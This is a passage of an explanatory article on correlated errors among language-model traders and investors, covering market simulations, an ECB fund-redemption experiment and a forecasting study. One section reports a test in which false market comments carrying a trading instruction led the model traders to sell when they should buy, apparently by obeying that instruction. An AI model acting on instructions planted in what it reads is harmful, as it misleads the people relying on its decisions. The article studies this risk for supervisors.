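| Model | Increase in order per unit of gap | Remaining pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Sonnet had the highest exam score of the three but left the largest pricing error because it traded most cautiously. All three did better than the noise traders, as expected, since the models had a signal of the share's value and the noise traders ignored that value. A one-line program that bought whenever the signal was above the price would probably have improved prices too. The models' similarity did not harm average pricing here because they were all responding to sound information, but Ross and colleagues report that peak instability increased.

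Next, every model trader received the same eight comments in each round. In the control condition, these were ordinary market remarks that pointed in different directions, and the models still kept prices closer to value than noise traders did. In the other condition, all eight were claims that the signal overstated the share's value by 25% to 30%, with an instruction to trade on the lower figure. Suppose the true value has just risen to $120 and the price is $100. A trader that believes the comments divides $120 by 1.25 or 1.3, concludes the share is worth between $92 and $96, and sells when it should buy.

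When all the traders in the market were models, the false comments raised the pricing error to between five and seven times that of a market of noise traders. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. The noise traders produced a smaller pricing error because they ignored the comments and their random orders tended to cancel out.

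It is unclear how much of this was an error of judgment, because the comments included an instruction that the models may simply have obeyed. People might have done the same, but Ross and colleagues did not test any. In a real market, some traders would miss the comments, distrust them or profit by betting against those who believed them.

Ross and colleagues use algebra to argue that mixing models from different families would not solve this problem. They divide the variance of non-corrective trading into a part that one family of models shares, a part that all traders share because they see the same information, and a part unique to each trader. If these are 4, 3 and 3, two traders from the same family have a correlation of (4 + 3)/10 = 0.7 and two from different families have a correlation of 3/10 = 0.3. Mixing families removes the effect of the first part but leaves the second, which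 false news increases. The argument is sound if the parts are separate, but the experiment did not test it because each simulated market contained only one model.

The simulations were also small. Ross and colleagues ran each condition five times in the first experiment and three times in the second, using a single share whose value they controlled. They varied the proportion of model traders but not the total number of traders, so they have not yet confirmed that the floor persists in a larger market. Even so, the effect of the false comments was large and occurred with all three models.

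### Thirty investors and one fund

Language models varied much more in an experiment about investors withdrawing money from a fund. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared the models with Q-learning agents, simple programs that learn by trial and error.

The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 must decide whether to redeem their shares now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so each redemption costs the investors who stay. If W investors redeem, each investor who stays receives

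2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do. An investor who expects a rush to redeem should therefore join it. Below θ = 0.5, everyone should redeem regardless of what others do, and above about 0.77, everyone should stay. In between, theory allows both outcomes.

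Anand and colleagues simulated the language-model investors by sending 30 separate requests to one model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. They ran three rounds for each condition. They trained the Q-learning agents for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times.

| Condition | Q-learning agents | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ | All redeem below about 0.56 and all stay above it | All agree below 0.5 and above 0.77, but split in between |
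| The fund may default | Nearly all redeem, even when the fund is strong | Almost no change |
| Each investor sees a slightly different estimate of θ | More redeem than theory predicts if the estimates are noisy | All use a similar cut-off |

The possibility of default should have made no difference, because it leaves the average payoff the same. In the version with default, an investor who stays receives twice the fraction in the formula with probability θ and nothing otherwise. But the Q-learning agents came to redeem almost every time because of what psychologists call the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which avoided even cold stoves after sitting on a hot one.

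Each agent keeps a running estimate of what staying is worth, and each time it stays, it moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. Suppose θ is 0.6 and the estimate is 1.2. One default lowers the estimate to 1.08 and a second lowers it to 0.97, which is less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The agent then redeems. Unless it happens to try staying again, it won't learn that staying is worth more, and it tries less and less often as training goes on.

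The agents also made this mistake together. When the fund defaulted, every agent that had stayed received nothing in the same round, so they all lowered their estimates. Each redemption then made staying less profitable for the rest. A random default had led to a systematic error, as may have happened with Upstart's lending model.

The language-model investors split for a different reason. In their written reasoning, they usually calculated correctly how many redemptions would make staying unprofitable, but they made different assumptions about what the others would do. Some assumed that everyone would choose what was best for the group, so they stayed. Others assumed that everyone would play safe, or prepared for the worst case, so they redeemed. The instructions gave them no reason to prefer one assumption over another. Anand and colleagues think that tiny numerical differences between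 the requests were enough to change whether the model stayed or redeemed.

Their assumptions became almost identical when each investor received a private estimate of θ. In one round with θ at 0.55, all 30 assumed that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some threshold. But their estimates differed, so 16 redeemed and 14 stayed.

### Why the two experiments need not conflict

Ross and colleagues compared the typical behaviour of different models, whereas Anand and colleagues compared copies of one model. Ross and colleagues averaged five responses before calculating any correlation, which removes much of the variation that Anand and colleagues set out to observe. A model's responses could therefore vary from one request to the next even if its typical behaviour is similar to that of other models.

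The tasks also differed. In the simulated market, a trader who sees a signal of 120 and a price of 100 should buy, whatever the other traders do. The fund's investors also had a clear choice when θ was very low or very high, and all 30 copies made the same one. They split only when finding the right choice required guessing what the others would do.

Shared commentary could remove that disagreement. In the market experiment, the eight false comments gave every trader the same reason to sell. If all 30 investors in the fund read the same warning that others were about to redeem, those who had expected others to stay invested might all change their minds. Researchers could test this by adding such a warning to the instructions when θ is between 0.5 and 0.77. If nearly everyone redeemed, the variety among copies would offer little protection in a panic, when investors are most likely to read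 the same news.

Both experiments are narrow. Anand and colleagues used a single DeepSeek language model, and the company has since released newer ones. Their investors each made only one decision, while the traders in Ross and colleagues' experiment could respond to prices that their own orders had moved.

### Whether the errors spread to human forecasters

Models can affect markets without placing any orders if enough people follow their advice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website that combines people's probability estimates for future events.

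Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the averaging formula, combining three forecasters with that correlation reduces error only as much as combining about 1.2 independent ones.

That correlation is weaker evidence of shared thinking than it seems. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so every forecaster's error for an event includes the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen and two people forecast each one by picking a random number between 0 and 1. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.75, because both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it does not. A fairer test would compare the models' forecasts separately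 for events that happened and events that did not. The average errors are better evidence of a shared bias, since all three models overestimated the chance of events, by between 7 and 14 percentage points.

Spiro tested whether people had picked up the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The combined human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts. But they also moved towards the truth, as forecasts usually do when news arrives, and the models' forecasts were partly right. After adjusting for this, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. The best estimate was that people moved about 1 point towards the models when the models were 40 points above the human forecast. The data were compatible with anything from 1 point away to 3 points towards them.

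The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as that estimate. It also used models from 2024 and 2025 to represent the advice that people could have received in early 2023. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled. Their combined forecasts scored 0.084 on a standard measure of squared error, compared with 0.161 for the best model, so they had little reason to defer to a model. People who ask a chatbot which shares to buy may be easier to influence.

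Spiro also compared errors by subject, such as health or technology. On questions from before ChatGPT, people and models tended to overestimate in the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87, possibly because the models learned human biases from their training text. The correlation was −0.28 for later questions, but with only five subjects, the change could easily be due to chance.

### Adoption and evidence of harm

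Financial authorities have begun to consider these risks, though the evidence so far is mostly theory and simulation. Ross and colleagues cite a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. According to their summary of the report, institutions' behaviour may become more uniform and harder to supervise if they adopt similar models for trading and risk management. The papers by Anand and colleagues carry a notice that the views are their own, though two of the four work at the ECB and Germany's central bank.

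Adoption figures are of little help in judging the danger of correlated mistakes. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets. That estimate does not separate language models from older methods, or show how many firms use the same model. The paper also notes that more private investors are asking language models for financial advice, but not whether the advice leads those investors to make the same trades.

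Neither they nor Ross and colleagues report a real market loss caused by language models. The losses of August 2007 were real, but they came from older statistical methods, and their cause was inferred from simulated strategies.

Anand and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers, which halt trading during a sharp fall, may help limit a rush to sell. Unlike one firm's kill switch, a circuit breaker stops every firm at once, so it can contain an error that many firms share. But a pause does not correct the error. In the false-commentary experiment, the traders received the same misleading comments in every round and would probably have resumed selling after a halt unless somebody had corrected the comments first.

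Ross and colleagues want regulators to measure how similarly different firms' models behave, as well as testing each model separately. European firms must already be able to identify the algorithm behind each order. If firms also recorded which language model each algorithm used, a regulator could check whether firms with the same model trade in the same direction after the same news more often than firms with different models or human traders.
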